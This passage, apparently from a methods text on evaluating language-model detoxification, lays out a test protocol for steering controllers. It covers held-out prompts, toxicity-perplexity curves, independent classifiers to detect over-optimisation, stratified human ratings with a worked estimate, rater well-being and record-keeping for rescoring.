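For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public parameters. Researchers who use a language model as the judge should publish its settings and instructions. Scores from a new judge won't be comparable with the old ones, but the old scores were already less comparable with one another than they appeared.

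### A test protocol

A sound test of a controller needs an evaluator that wasn't used to train it, human ratings, saved outputs, and a classifier with a fixed version.

The developer starts with prompts that were not used to train the controller or choose the strength. The base model continues each prompt without steering and at several strengths, with the same sampling settings throughout. To compare rival methods, the developer reruns them on the same prompts or at least scores their original outputs with the same judge. The comparison should use full curves of toxicity against perplexity, as Troshin and colleagues do, because a method can win at any single point just by steering harder. Troshin and colleagues also report MAUVE, which measures how far the distribution of steered texts differs from that of unsteered texts. The developer should report distinct n-grams along with the curves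 and MAUVE.

To score text automatically, the developer downloads a classifier with public parameters and keeps a copy of the exact file. This classifier should be trained on different data from the labelling classifier. Reporting both classifiers' scores is useful because a gap that grows with the steering strength is a sign of over-optimisation. The developer should also report the share of all continuations that are toxic alongside the two usual metrics, since a few false flags affect it less.

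People then rate a sample from each version without knowing which version wrote it. Welbl and colleagues' method of including extra high-scoring texts saves effort, but the low-scoring texts need attention too. Suppose a controller writes 250,000 continuations, the judge flags 1,000, and people rate 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They find 60 toxic texts in the first group and one in the second. The estimated toxic share is

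(1,000 × 0.30 + 249,000 × 0.005) / 250,000 = 0.6%.

About four fifths of that estimate comes from the single toxic text among the 200 unflagged texts rated. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8%, so most of the ratings should go to unflagged texts. A second classifier can help pick out suspicious ones to rate, provided the developer weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

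Small samples are not enough to rank good controllers. In a separate test with 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, Welbl and colleagues found average human toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 for their most heavily filtered model, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. That was precise enough to confirm a large improvement over the unfiltered model's 0.10 and 0.11, but not to distinguish between two strongly detoxified models.

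Reading abusive text for hours is also hard on raters. Welbl and colleagues let them decline the task or alternate it with other work, and monitored their well-being with a survey.

Finally, the developer stores everything needed to repeat the scoring. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes a workable format in which structured files hold the prompts, continuations, complete classifier responses and other details of each run. Pozzobon and colleagues add the date of scoring. They also advise anyone maintaining a running benchmark to keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If the control scores have changed, the older models need new scores too.
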